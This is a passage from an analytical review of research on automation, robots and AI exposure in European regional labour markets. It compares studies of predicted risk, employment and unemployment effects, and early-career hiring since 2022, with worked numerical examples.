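Crowley, Doran and McCann (2021), in *The vulnerability of European regional labour markets to job automation*, applied the scores to about 1.55 million people working in 24 countries in 2018. The European survey has fewer occupational categories than the American data, so they averaged the 702 scores into 122. For each region, they calculated the percentage of workers in occupations with a score above 0.7. The average was about 30%. Norway had the lowest share of any country and Romania the highest, and high-risk regions clustered in eastern Europe, around the Mediterranean and on the western edge of the continent.

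Their statistical model relates this share to four characteristics of the region, with country dummies and controls for education, innovation, age, GDP per head and unemployment:

- Specialisation, measured by a Herfindahl index of jobs across detailed industries, had no significant link with predicted risk.
- Related variety had no significant link either.
- Regions with more unrelated variety had a smaller share of high-risk jobs.
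- Densely populated regions also had a smaller share.

The results were the same when Crowley and colleagues added the region's broad sectors to the model, and again when they added its main occupational groups. Regions with many clerks, craft workers or machine operators had more jobs at risk. Crowley and colleagues conclude that the occupations a region specialises in matter, rather than specialisation itself.

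They attribute the result for unrelated variety to the portfolio effect, and suggest that varied and dense regions are better able to adapt to automation. But their data cannot show this. Each occupation has the same risk score in every region, so a payroll clerk's score does not depend on what other industries are nearby. The data can therefore show only whether more varied regions have fewer workers in high-risk occupations. They also do not record job losses or whether people who lose their jobs find others. If two regions have 40% and 30% of their jobs in high-risk occupations and a tenth of those jobs disappear, they lose 4% and 3% of all jobs. The study does not cover what happens after that, which is what the four views disagree about.

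The link between variety and risk may also come from the industries in which less varied regions specialise. Suppose that 50% of jobs in manufacturing, 30% in trade and 15% in business services are high-risk. The table gives the results for three invented regions.

| Region | Manufacturing (%) | Trade (%) | Business services (%) | Unrelated variety | High-risk jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
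| Factory region | 60 | 20 | 20 | 1.37 | 39 |
| Even region | 33 | 33 | 33 | 1.58 | 32 |
| Office region | 20 | 20 | 60 | 1.37 | 25 |

If most specialised regions are like the factory region, variety will be associated with lower automation risk, and if most are like the office region, it will be associated with higher risk. The result held when Crowley and colleagues controlled for sector shares, so those shares don't explain all of it. But the jobs within a sector can also differ between regions. A varied region may have a manufacturer's head office while a less varied one has the assembly line.

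Crowley and colleagues also found that regions with higher unemployment had fewer jobs at risk of automation in two of the three versions of their model. They suggest that employers there may already have automated. This makes low predicted risk less reassuring, since a region that lost its factories twenty years ago would be rated low-risk because it has few factory jobs left to lose.

Predictions also depend on the technology. Burzynski and colleagues used a model of 100 European regions to project the effects of robots and computers over 15 years. Average welfare was projected to rise in about 80 of the regions, with the largest gain, 20%, in the Belgian province of Liège. It was projected to fall by 10% in the Paris region, which is among the densest and most varied in Europe. Unlike Crowley and colleagues' scores, the projection allows people to change occupation, sector and region.

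### Did the exposed regions lose jobs?

Riccio, Staccioli and Virgillito (2025), in *European regional employment and exposure to labour-saving technical change*, compared predicted exposure with later changes in employment. Their exposure scores come from robot patents that describe saving labour. Montobbio and colleagues had earlier measured how closely the wording of the patents' technology classes matches the tasks in each American occupation. The scores run from 0 to 1. Manufacturing labourers have the highest score, truck and bus drivers have 0.75, cashiers have 0.07 and lawyers have 0.

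The resulting map is very different from Crowley and colleagues'. Germany, northern Italy and the Czech Republic are among the most exposed, while southern Italy is among the least. One reason is that clerks, who score among the highest on Frey and Osborne's method, mostly score low here because robots do not do office work. Riccio and colleagues also point out that southern Italy has already lost much of its industry.

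They followed employment in NUTS 2 regions from 2011 to 2023, controlling for education, investment, how easily firms could move the region's jobs abroad, and manufacturing's share of jobs, and including country dummies. If a region's exposure was 10% higher, its employment grew about 0.5% less over the next three years, 0.7% less over five and 1.1% less over ten. They then repeated the three-year estimate for different groups of regions.

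| Regions | Change in employment over three years if exposure is 10% higher (%) | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.5 | yes |
| More manufacturing than the median | −0.6 | no |
| Less manufacturing than the median | −0.5 | no |
| Low wages | −0.8 | yes |
| High wages | 0.0 | no |
| Closely tied to international supply chains | −1.0 | yes |
| Less closely tied | −0.3 | no |
| Eastern Europe | −3.3 | yes |
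| Southern Europe and France | −0.6 | no |
| Germany, the Nordic EU countries, Austria, Switzerland and the Low Countries | +0.4 | no |

Riccio and colleagues' estimates show that southern Europe was more resilient than the east, the opposite of what they write in their conclusions. They also stress the vulnerability of manufacturing regions, although the difference between regions with more and less manufacturing is far too small to be meaningful. They recommend diversification to soften the effects of automation, but their model has no measure of diversification, so this advice does not follow from their results.

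It's also unclear how much of the job loss in exposed regions was due to robots. Construction has the highest exposure of any sector on the study's measure, and the study begins in 2011, when building jobs were still disappearing in Spain and Greece. Regions with many builders would have lost jobs even without robots. The model controls for manufacturing's share of employment but not construction's, and its country and year dummies do not capture a slump that hit one country in particular years. In eastern Europe, capital cities have few exposed jobs and may have grown faster than the rest of the country for many other reasons.

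### Robots and local employment

Studies of robots try to get closer to the cause by estimating how many robots each region's employers installed. There are no good regional counts, so most researchers use national figures for each industry from the International Federation of Robotics and divide them up. If sᵣᵢ is the share of region r's jobs in industry i at the start of the period, and ΔRᵢ is the increase in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally, then

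robot exposureᵣ = Σᵢ sᵣᵢ · ΔRᵢ.

Economists call this a shift-share measure. Suppose that robots per 1,000 workers rise by 60 in car making, by 5 in the rest of manufacturing and not at all elsewhere. A region with 20% of its jobs in car making and 20% in other manufacturing has an exposure of 12 + 1 = 13 robots per 1,000 workers. A region that also has 40% of its jobs in manufacturing, but none in car making, has an exposure of only 2.

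Firms may buy robots because business is good, which would make robots look better for employment than they are. Researchers therefore often predict how many robots an industry installed at home from the number the same industry installed in other countries. This only reduces the problem, because orders from abroad can rise in all these countries at once.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used this method for German local labour markets in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*. Places with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained as many in services. An earlier version, *German Robots* (2017), estimated the loss at about two manufacturing jobs per robot, or 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014. Workers already employed tended to stay with their employer and take on new tasks, while young people entering the labour market found fewer factory jobs. Many of these young people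 could start in services instead, which would keep the rise in unemployment small.

The German result was that local labour markets specialised in robot-using industries did not lose jobs overall, as new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. A region can specialise in cars and still have many other industries, though, and the published averages do not show whether the new service jobs appeared mainly in the more varied places. Grimm and Gathmann (2022), as summarised by Burzynski and colleagues, instead measured German exposure with patents and found that service jobs replaced only some of the lost factory jobs.

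Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages* (2018), a paper for the Brussels research institute Bruegel. They compared regions of Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden between 1995 and 2007. For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, the employment rate fell by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. In the example above, the region with the car industry has 11 more robots per 1,000 workers than the other, so its employment rate would fall by about 2 points more. Employment fell most among young people and workers with a mid-level education, and there was no clear effect on wages.

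The studies may differ partly because they cover different years. Estimates for European regions are mostly small and negative for 1995–2005, and mostly positive for 2005–2015. Jestl (2024), who covers EU regions from 2001 to 2016, found only a weak effect on total employment, with losses in manufacturing and gains elsewhere. Robots seem to have moved jobs from factories to services without greatly changing the total, though the balance varies from place to place.

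### Robots and unemployment

All of those results are for employment. Bachmann and colleagues are the most useful source on unemployment because they studied people moving in and out of it. They used European survey data on 16 countries from 1998 to 2017. People in the survey reported whether they had work and whether they had it a year earlier, which let the researchers estimate how robots affected the chances of losing and finding a job. They controlled for trade, investment and changes in demand, and predicted robot use in each country from robot use in comparable countries.

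On average, people in jobs with more exposure to robots were slightly less likely to become unemployed, and unemployed people were slightly more likely to find work. Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the increase in robot use after 2004 had raised employment by 1–2% of the working-age population by 2018, mainly because fewer people lost their jobs. In the earlier example of monthly job flows, even a small drop in the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, from 1% to 0.95%, would cut the unemployment rate from 4.8% to 4.5%.

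The effect of robots depended on labour costs. In countries where labour was cheap at the start, such as Poland, Slovakia and Hungary, robots reduced job losses the most and helped people find work. In the countries with the most expensive labour, including the Nordic countries, Germany and Belgium, robots made it slightly harder to find work. This pattern is consistent with firms saving more when they replace expensive workers.

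Riccio and colleagues found the largest losses in low-wage regions and in eastern Europe, which seems to contradict this. But Bachmann and colleagues compare countries, while Riccio and colleagues use country dummies and so compare regions within each country. A new car plant can bring robots and jobs to Slovakia as a whole while older factories elsewhere in the country shed workers. The two studies also cover different years, and many of the occupations Riccio and colleagues count as exposed may not have had any robots.

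Bachmann and colleagues left out people who entered or left the labour force, such as a welder who retires early because of a robot. The data also miss anyone who lost a job and found another within the same year. Exposure to robots depends on a worker's country, industry and occupation, not region, so the study cannot show whether people in diversified regions fared better.

### Do robots do less harm in varied regions?

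A direct test would need a model that lets the effect of robots change with variety, such as

Δuᵣ = a + b · robotsᵣ + c · varietyᵣ + d · (robotsᵣ × varietyᵣ) + error,

where Δu is the change in the unemployment rate. The coefficient c shows whether varied regions did better in general. The one that matters is d, which would be negative if robots raised unemployment less in varied regions. No published study seems to have estimated it for the regions of Europe.

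*Robots and the productivity of local manufacturing systems in Emilia-Romagna* (Antonietti, Cattani and Pedrini, 2023) used data on 15 industries in 39 local labour markets in one Italian region from 2008 to 2017. Three years after exposure to robots rose, employment had fallen, mainly in routine jobs. The loss was smaller, or vanished, where different industries employed people in similar occupations. It was also smaller in industrial districts. The study is only indirect evidence on diversification and unemployment, because it measured employment and the similarity of jobs across industries, not the number of industries.

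That supports the second view, that laid-off workers need related jobs nearby. It is somewhat reassuring given Fan's finding that automation threatens similar occupations together. Perhaps the industries in Emilia-Romagna did not all buy robots at the same time, so one could still hire the welders another no longer needed. But Emilia-Romagna is a rich industrial region, and 39 labour markets is a small sample for this kind of test. The study's result for complexity is also unclear, because its abstract links smaller losses to less complex work, while a summary from the University of Padua, where Antonietti works, links them to more complex work.

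*Heterogeneous Adjustments of Employment to Automation Technologies* (Ciarli, Jaccoud and Petit, 2022) covers 144 NUTS 2 regions in seven countries from 1996 to 2017, but only manufacturing jobs. In the average region, a 10% increase in robots was associated with 0.5% more jobs in the same industry that year, but 0.7% fewer after 13 years. A study that stopped after five years would therefore miss the job losses.

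Ciarli and colleagues also sorted regions into three types. In low-tech regions, such as most of Spain and southern Italy, a 10% increase in robots was associated with about 2% more manufacturing jobs for the first six years. In high-tech manufacturing regions, early gains turned into losses. In knowledge-intensive regions, which include London, Paris, Berlin and Vienna, more robots were associated with lower manufacturing employment throughout. These are large, dense regions of the kind that looked safest in Crowley and colleagues' predictions, but they have little manufacturing. If a city has 8% of its jobs in factories and loses 2% of those, it loses only 0.16% of all its jobs. Ciarli and colleagues did not check whether the workers moved into services.

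The differences between the three types of region were not due to the mix of high-tech and low-tech industries within manufacturing. This is evidence that the kind of region matters as well as the kind of factory, but it does not isolate the effect of variety, because the three types also differ in education, wages and the size of their service sectors.

Variety may also affect how many robots a region gets. Nuccio, Guerzoni and colleagues (2025), in *The diffusion of industrial robots in Europe*, compared 137 regions in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom after the financial crisis. Country was the main influence on adoption, but education and related variety also mattered. This makes it harder to test whether variety affects how well regions cope with robots, because regions with different degrees of variety may also differ in how many robots they have.

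### Changing jobs in large Swedish cities

A large, dense labour market could also protect people by making it easier to move into safer work before a machine takes over their job. Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel (2020), in *Automation risk along individual careers*, tested this by following Swedish workers from 2005 to 2013, using Frey and Osborne's scores for the automation risk of each occupation.

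People who worked in Stockholm, Gothenburg or Malmö had automation risk scores 6.8 percentage points lower on average than people in small regions, partly because the cities have more graduates. The gap shrank to about 3 points after the researchers adjusted for education, age and other characteristics, and to 0.3 points when they compared the same people in different places. Cities therefore appear safer mostly because of who lives there.

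Workers in big cities still have a small advantage that builds up over time. In the published version, *Reducing automation risk through career mobility*, Czaller and colleagues studied occupation changes in a 10% sample of workers, leaving out the years in which people moved between types of region. Working in one of the three big cities raised the odds of switching to a lower-risk occupation by 19.5%. For example, if 5% of workers in a small region make such a switch in a year, about 6% would in a big city. Workers in the big cities were also more likely to move to occupations at least 10 points safer, and less likely to make equally large moves in the other direction. Other large towns, such as Umeå and Linköping, offered no such advantage.

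Most of the switches that explain the advantage were moves between firms, not promotions within one, as Simon's argument about vacancies would predict. But the benefits went mainly to graduates, men and people born in Sweden. In the earlier version, workers without a degree gained once, when they moved to a city and found a safer job there, but did not gain more by staying. A machine operator in a small town would therefore have to move to a city to benefit.

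Czaller and colleagues measured the size of labour markets, not their variety, and a lower automation risk score does not show that a worker kept a job. Their comparison of the same people over time also relies on the 12% of workers who moved between types of region, who were younger and better educated than the rest. Sweden's largest cities accounted for 58% of the country's new jobs and 65% of its new low-risk jobs in those years, so workers there may have found safer jobs because employers were hiring, regardless of the mix of industries.

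## AI in European regions

Large, well-educated cities looked safest in predictions of automation risk, because few people there do routine factory work. But AI can do part of the work of lawyers, analysts and programmers, who are concentrated in those cities. Many of the regions where unemployment rose most after 2008 have few such jobs. If exposure to AI led directly to job losses, the ranking of vulnerable regions might be nearly the reverse of the one in that recession.

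### How AI exposure scores work

Many European studies use scores that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. They took ten applications of AI, such as translation, image recognition and strategy games, and 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension, originality and body coordination. About 2,000 people in an online survey judged whether each application had anything to do with each ability. The total over the ten applications is the exposure of ability j, written Aⱼ. The score of occupation k is the average exposure of the abilities it needs:

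AIOEₖ = Σⱼ AⱼLⱼₖIⱼₖ / Σⱼ LⱼₖIⱼₖ,

where Lⱼₖ is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and Iⱼₖ is how important it is there.

Suppose the only two abilities were written comprehension, with an exposure of 8, and physical strength, with an exposure of 1. A clerk with weights (L × I) of 20 and 1 would score (8 × 20 + 1 × 1) / 21 = 7.7, and a builder with weights of 4 and 16 would score 2.4.

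Researchers usually rescale the scores so that the average is 0. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger, 2023) lists the results for 126 European occupations. Mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians score highest, at 1.66, and finance and legal professionals score 1.63. General office clerks score 1.44, cleaners −1.64, and labourers in mining and construction −1.78.

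Lawyers and office clerks have similar scores, but AI might do most of a clerk's job while helping a lawyer take on more clients. Felten and colleagues designed the scores not to distinguish between replacing workers and helping them. Like most exposure scores, they leave out whether employers use AI. Across European countries, the correlation between exposure and the share of firms using AI is 0.57, so exposure accounts for about a third of the variation in use. The scores also omit robots that AI makes more flexible, which matters for factory regions. The survey took place before ChatGPT existed, and European studies have to assume that a job needs the same abilities in Europe as in the United States.

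Newer approaches try to fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* considers what AI can do, where human judgement and accountability remain central, how demand might change as costs fall, and how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI sells the technology, so it has a commercial interest in the findings, but its objection to relying on a single score is sound.

### Which regions are exposed

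On Felten's scores, exposure to AI is high in the regions of Paris, Vienna, Berlin, Warsaw and Prague, and very low in many regions of Spain, Italy, Romania and Bulgaria. *Diverging paths* (Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger, 2025) groups European regions into four clusters by exposure, robot use, research spending, skills and industries. The table gives each cluster's averages, with exposure in standard deviations from the average region. The last column shows the change in the unemployment rate between 2008 and 2013 for the seven regions compared at the start.

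| Cluster | AI exposure | Robots per 1,000 workers | Graduates (% of workers) | Employment growth, 2011–18 (%) | Change in unemployment, 2008–13 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech service and capital regions | +0.94 | 5.5 | 41 | 6.0 | Berlin −4.5 |
| Advanced manufacturing core | +0.20 | 15.3 | 29 | 9.4 | Lombardia +4.4 |
| Southern periphery | −0.62 | 4.2 | 29 | 4.8 | Andalucía +18.5, Kriti +18.1, Dytiki Makedonia +19.3 |
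| Eastern periphery | −0.66 | 3.3 | 27 | 14.2 | Dolnośląskie +2.2, Latvia +4.4 |

The ranking is partly reversed for these seven regions. The three with the largest rises in unemployment are in a cluster with little exposure to AI, and Berlin, where unemployment fell, is in the most exposed cluster. But that cluster also includes Ireland, Madrid and Athens, which all had severe slumps after 2008. In the east, exposure is low both in Poland, which did well in that recession, and in Latvia, which did badly.

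The ranking also depends on which exposure score is used. *The Geography of New Technology* (Cnossen and Koster, 2024) covers 227 NUTS 2 regions and uses Michael Webb's separate scores for AI, software and industrial robots, which are based on comparing the wording of patents with job descriptions. On average, Romania, Poland and Greece were among the countries most exposed to all three. Greece would then rank near the top both for how hard the last big recession hit its regions and for their exposure to AI.

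The two methods give more similar results within countries. Comparing regions of the same country, Cnossen and Koster found that a region with 10 percentage points more graduates, and correspondingly fewer people with only secondary education, scored about 5 points higher for AI on a scale of 0 to 100 and 2.5 points lower for robots. Splitting manufacturing into more detailed groups reduces the AI difference to 1.4 points. Densely populated regions were also more exposed to AI. Romania can therefore score above Sweden even though better-educated regions in each country score higher than otherwise similar ones.

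Scores are high in the east partly because manufacturing regions were more exposed to all three technologies on Webb's measure. That cannot explain the high scores in Greece, which has little manufacturing. Webb's definition of AI is older and centres on machine learning, while the current concern is mostly about language models. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, a comparison of countries, found a correlation of 0.99 between countries' exposure on Felten's scores and on later ones by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much time language models could save on each task. Felten's map is therefore probably the better guide to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request.

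Cnossen and Koster also show that the correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to robots varies across Europe. It is −0.64 in the Nordic regions and −0.53 in western Europe, where regions more exposed to one tend to be less exposed to the other. It is 0.77 in the east and 0.82 in the south, where regions more exposed to one also tend to be more exposed to the other.

### From exposure to use

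*The geography of artificial intelligence in European regions* (Buarque, Casas and colleagues, 2026, *Regional Studies*) compares six AI indicators for the EU's NUTS 2 regions. Two measure innovation, through the number of AI patents and how closely a region's AI patents connect with its other technologies. Two are exposure scores, one of them Felten's. The last two measure actual use, one as reported by workers and the other as reported by firms.

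Exposure to AI and its use by workers were widespread, but AI patents and use by firms were concentrated in a few rich regions. Helsinki has far fewer AI patents than the big German manufacturing regions, but its patents connect closely with work in logistics, robotics and medical diagnostics. Regions with higher GDP per head scored higher on all six indicators. Education was linked strongly to exposure and more weakly to patents and use by firms, so having many graduates is not enough to make local employers adopt AI. Regions more open to trade had lower exposure and fewer AI patents, which suggests that AI in Europe has more to do with services than with export manufacturing.

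AI use has since grown quickly. In a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of 11 euro area countries, 52% of workers used AI on the job in 2026, up from 26% in 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). Younger and better-educated people used it most. The share of European firms using AI rose from 8% to 20% in two years, with the north ahead of the south and east (Oxford Economics, *The North–South regional divide in AI adoption*, 2026). These figures fit the gap Buarque and colleagues describe, where many workers use AI before their employers have organised its use, although the ECB figures are shares of workers and the Oxford Economics figures are shares of firms.

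### Employment from 2011 to 2018

The earlier version of the study by Guarascio and colleagues tested whether AI exposure was associated with job growth in 202 regions between 2011 and 2018. The model gives each region its own average growth rate and controls for its workforce, firm size, and manufacturing share. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with employment growth about 2.3 percentage points higher the following year.

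This effect is very large compared with average employment growth of about 1.1% a year. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average region and a typical capital or high-tech service region, and no region's mix of occupations changes that much in a few years. The estimate comes from much smaller changes within each region. When Guarascio and colleagues compared regions with one another instead, the estimate was 0.26 points and not statistically significant.

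They also tried to isolate the effect of AI by using the share of daily internet users as an instrumental variable for exposure. This instrument is doubtful because internet use also affects jobs through online shopping and remote work. The estimates remained positive but ranged from 0.5 to 6.7 points depending on the controls.

The link between exposure to AI and job growth seemed to be weaker in regions with more robots. It was 2.7 points in a region without robots, about 1 point at the average of 5.7 robots per 1,000 workers, and zero at nine or ten. For car-making regions such as Braunschweig, which have more robots than that, the model implies that more exposure to AI goes with slower job growth. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used internet users to predict exposure.

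The published article replaces the regression with plots of exposure against employment growth within each cluster. The line slopes upwards in the high-tech service regions and in the manufacturing core, where the earlier model implied the opposite. It is nearly flat in the south. Across the clusters there is no positive link, since employment grew fastest in the east, which has the lowest exposure. Guarascio and colleagues attribute that growth to labour-intensive manufacturing, not to AI.

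The data end in 2018, when few firms used any kind of AI and nearly four years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The positive link most likely arose because professional and office jobs, which score high on exposure, were growing anyway. Exposed regions were doing well before generative AI arrived, but this is not evidence that they will do well now.

### Early-career jobs since 2022

In *Across the Atlantic* (2026), Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues compared employment in large firms in the EU and the United States from January 2021 to October 2025. Their data come mainly from online résumés and cover 2,150 companies in the EU and 3,907 in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment in each group by seniority.

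A company may have cut junior jobs because it was losing customers. To remove such effects, the researchers used a model that in simplified form is

log E[y_fqt] = α_fq + β_ft + γ_qt,

where y is the number of people that firm f employs in exposure group q in month t. The term α covers the firm's usual staffing in that group, and β covers anything that affects all of the firm's groups in that month. What remains is γ, the change in an exposed group relative to the least exposed group in the same firm. Suppose a firm had 100 juniors in the least exposed occupations and 100 in the most exposed in October 2022, and has 94 and 90 three years later. The 6% fall in the least exposed group counts as firm-wide, and γ is log(90/94), or about −4%.

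| Change from October 2022 to October 2025 (%) | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All entry-level jobs | −8.1 | −8.6 |
| All junior jobs | −6.4 | −7.2 |
| All associate-level jobs (the next level up) | +17.2 | +10.3 |
| Entry-level jobs, most exposed group relative to least exposed, within firms | −3.2 | −3.1 |
| Junior jobs, most exposed group relative to least exposed, within firms | −4.0 | −5.3 |

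Early-career jobs therefore shrank on both sides of the Atlantic, and a gap of 3% to 5% between the most and least exposed groups remains after accounting for firm-wide changes. European workers generally have more protection against dismissal, but firms can cut entry-level jobs without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people or by promoting juniors and not replacing them. Growth at the next level of seniority suggests that promotion played some part.

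*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), an updated version of the American study that Fan cites, shows a much larger effect. It uses payroll records and finds a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, even after controlling for firm-level shocks. The two studies cover different firms, and one groups workers by age and the other by rank.

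The gap that Bagnoli and colleagues found may not be due to AI. They based their exposure score on the tone of news coverage about tasks. They chose it over a more standard score partly because it sorted the fall in junior jobs at 30 large American companies into the expected order, which makes a link between exposure and job losses more likely to appear. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) raises the more general concern that exposed jobs are also more sensitive to the state of the economy. The ECB began raising interest rates in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. If a firm responds to higher rates by cutting junior analysts but not junior warehouse staff, the model will count the difference as an effect of exposure.

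Firms with fewer than 300 jobs in the region are missing too. This is a serious gap in countries like Italy, where small firms employ many people. Other European results are mixed. Bagnoli and colleagues cite a Finnish study of the whole population that found no measurable difference between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years, and a British study that found losses concentrated in junior posts.

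In the EU, senior staff in occupations exposed to AI did better than entry-level staff. The correlation between an occupation's exposure and the change in its share of jobs, weighted by occupation size, was −0.22 at entry level and positive for the most senior staff. In the United States, it was only −0.09 at entry level and close to zero for senior staff. The study does not break down the European results by region.

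### Hiring, vacancies and unemployment in 2026

In Germany, employment of people starting their careers is falling in occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment is stable, according to ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), which introduces an early indicator.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts were ending as well, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was no different from that at other firms. If hiring and departures fall together, the unemployment rate may not move. In the earlier example of monthly job flows, unemployment still settles at 4.8% if the share of workers who lose their jobs and the share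 of the unemployed who find one both fall by a tenth, although unemployed people then take longer to find work.

Vacancies have also generally grown more slowly in industries exposed to AI since the second half of 2022, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported in *Goldman* (Colliander, 2026). This period again coincides with the rise in interest rates. An ECB analysis from March found no clear evidence that AI was replacing workers in European companies, and many firms that used it were more likely to hire (Cyprus Mail, *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds*, 2026). This may be because growing firms are more willing to try new technology.

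Evidence on unemployment itself is limited. The ECB (2026) reports that the youth unemployment rate in the euro area was 2.4 times the total rate in early 2026, up from 2.1 times in early 2023. At a constant total rate of 6.5%, youth unemployment would have risen from 13.7% to 15.6%. Young people usually suffer more when the labour market weakens, as it has since 2023, so the ratio alone cannot show whether AI is responsible.

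*Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* finds that one extra unit of AI exposure is associated with a national unemployment rate 1.8 percentage points lower after 2018. It uses an index of government readiness for AI to try to isolate AI's effect, but countries that score well on such an index tend to be richer and have low unemployment anyway.

No published study seems to have compared the rise in unemployment since 2022 across European regions with different exposure to AI, and the data needed may be slow to arrive. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, report that a workshop in Brussels ranked the signals the EU should follow. Its four priorities, none of them regional, were junior vacancies, exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of GDP.

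### Do complex regions gain or lose?

On an optimistic reading, complex regions will gain from AI because they are best able to use it. They have the graduates, the research and the large firms, and new technologies tend to spread first where related ones already exist. Guarascio and colleagues expect AI to complement skilled work in capital regions, and to be more of a threat in eastern Europe if it makes machines better at simple factory work. *New Approaches to Measuring AI Contribution to Innovation Across European Regions* (Bruno, Castellano and Punzo, 2025) found that firms' use of AI was associated with more innovation, especially in the north and west, although exposure to AI also seemed to help less developed eastern regions catch up. More innovation does not necessarily mean more jobs, but the growth of senior jobs in exposed European occupations also fits the optimistic reading.

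The pessimistic view is that complex regions will lose because they specialise in work that AI now does. *Unslicing the pie*, a study of European regions since 2000, found that each doubling of a region's AI innovation was associated with a 0.7% to 1.6% fall in labour's share of income, mainly because pay and employment worsened for highly skilled workers. The total effect was small, at most about half a percentage point from an average share of 52%. The study measures the effect in regions that invent AI, but far more regions will use it.

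The two readings differ mainly in what happens to experienced workers. In a hypothetical capital region with a million active people, 60,000 are unemployed and 360,000 work in exposed occupations, including 60,000 early in their careers. If 5% of the early-career jobs disappear and everyone affected looks for work, unemployment rises from 6% to 6.3%. A 1% increase in the 300,000 more senior jobs would offset the loss in total employment, but it would not help the young people, who cannot fill senior posts. If AI instead eliminated 10% of all exposed jobs, unemployment would rise to 9.6%, as in a bad recession. In a tourist region with the same active population and initial unemployment but a third as many exposed jobs, the same percentage loss would raise unemployment to 7.2%.

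In the data so far, Europe looks like the milder case. These data mostly cover a period when far fewer people used AI than now, so they are a weak guide to the next few years.

Even in the milder case, unemployment may not rise where the jobs are lost. Many graduates move from poorer regions to capitals for their first job. If employers in Milan hire fewer of them, some will stay in Calabria and count as unemployed there. Unemployment could then rise in a region with little exposure to AI, and comparing regional exposure with regional unemployment would miss the connection.
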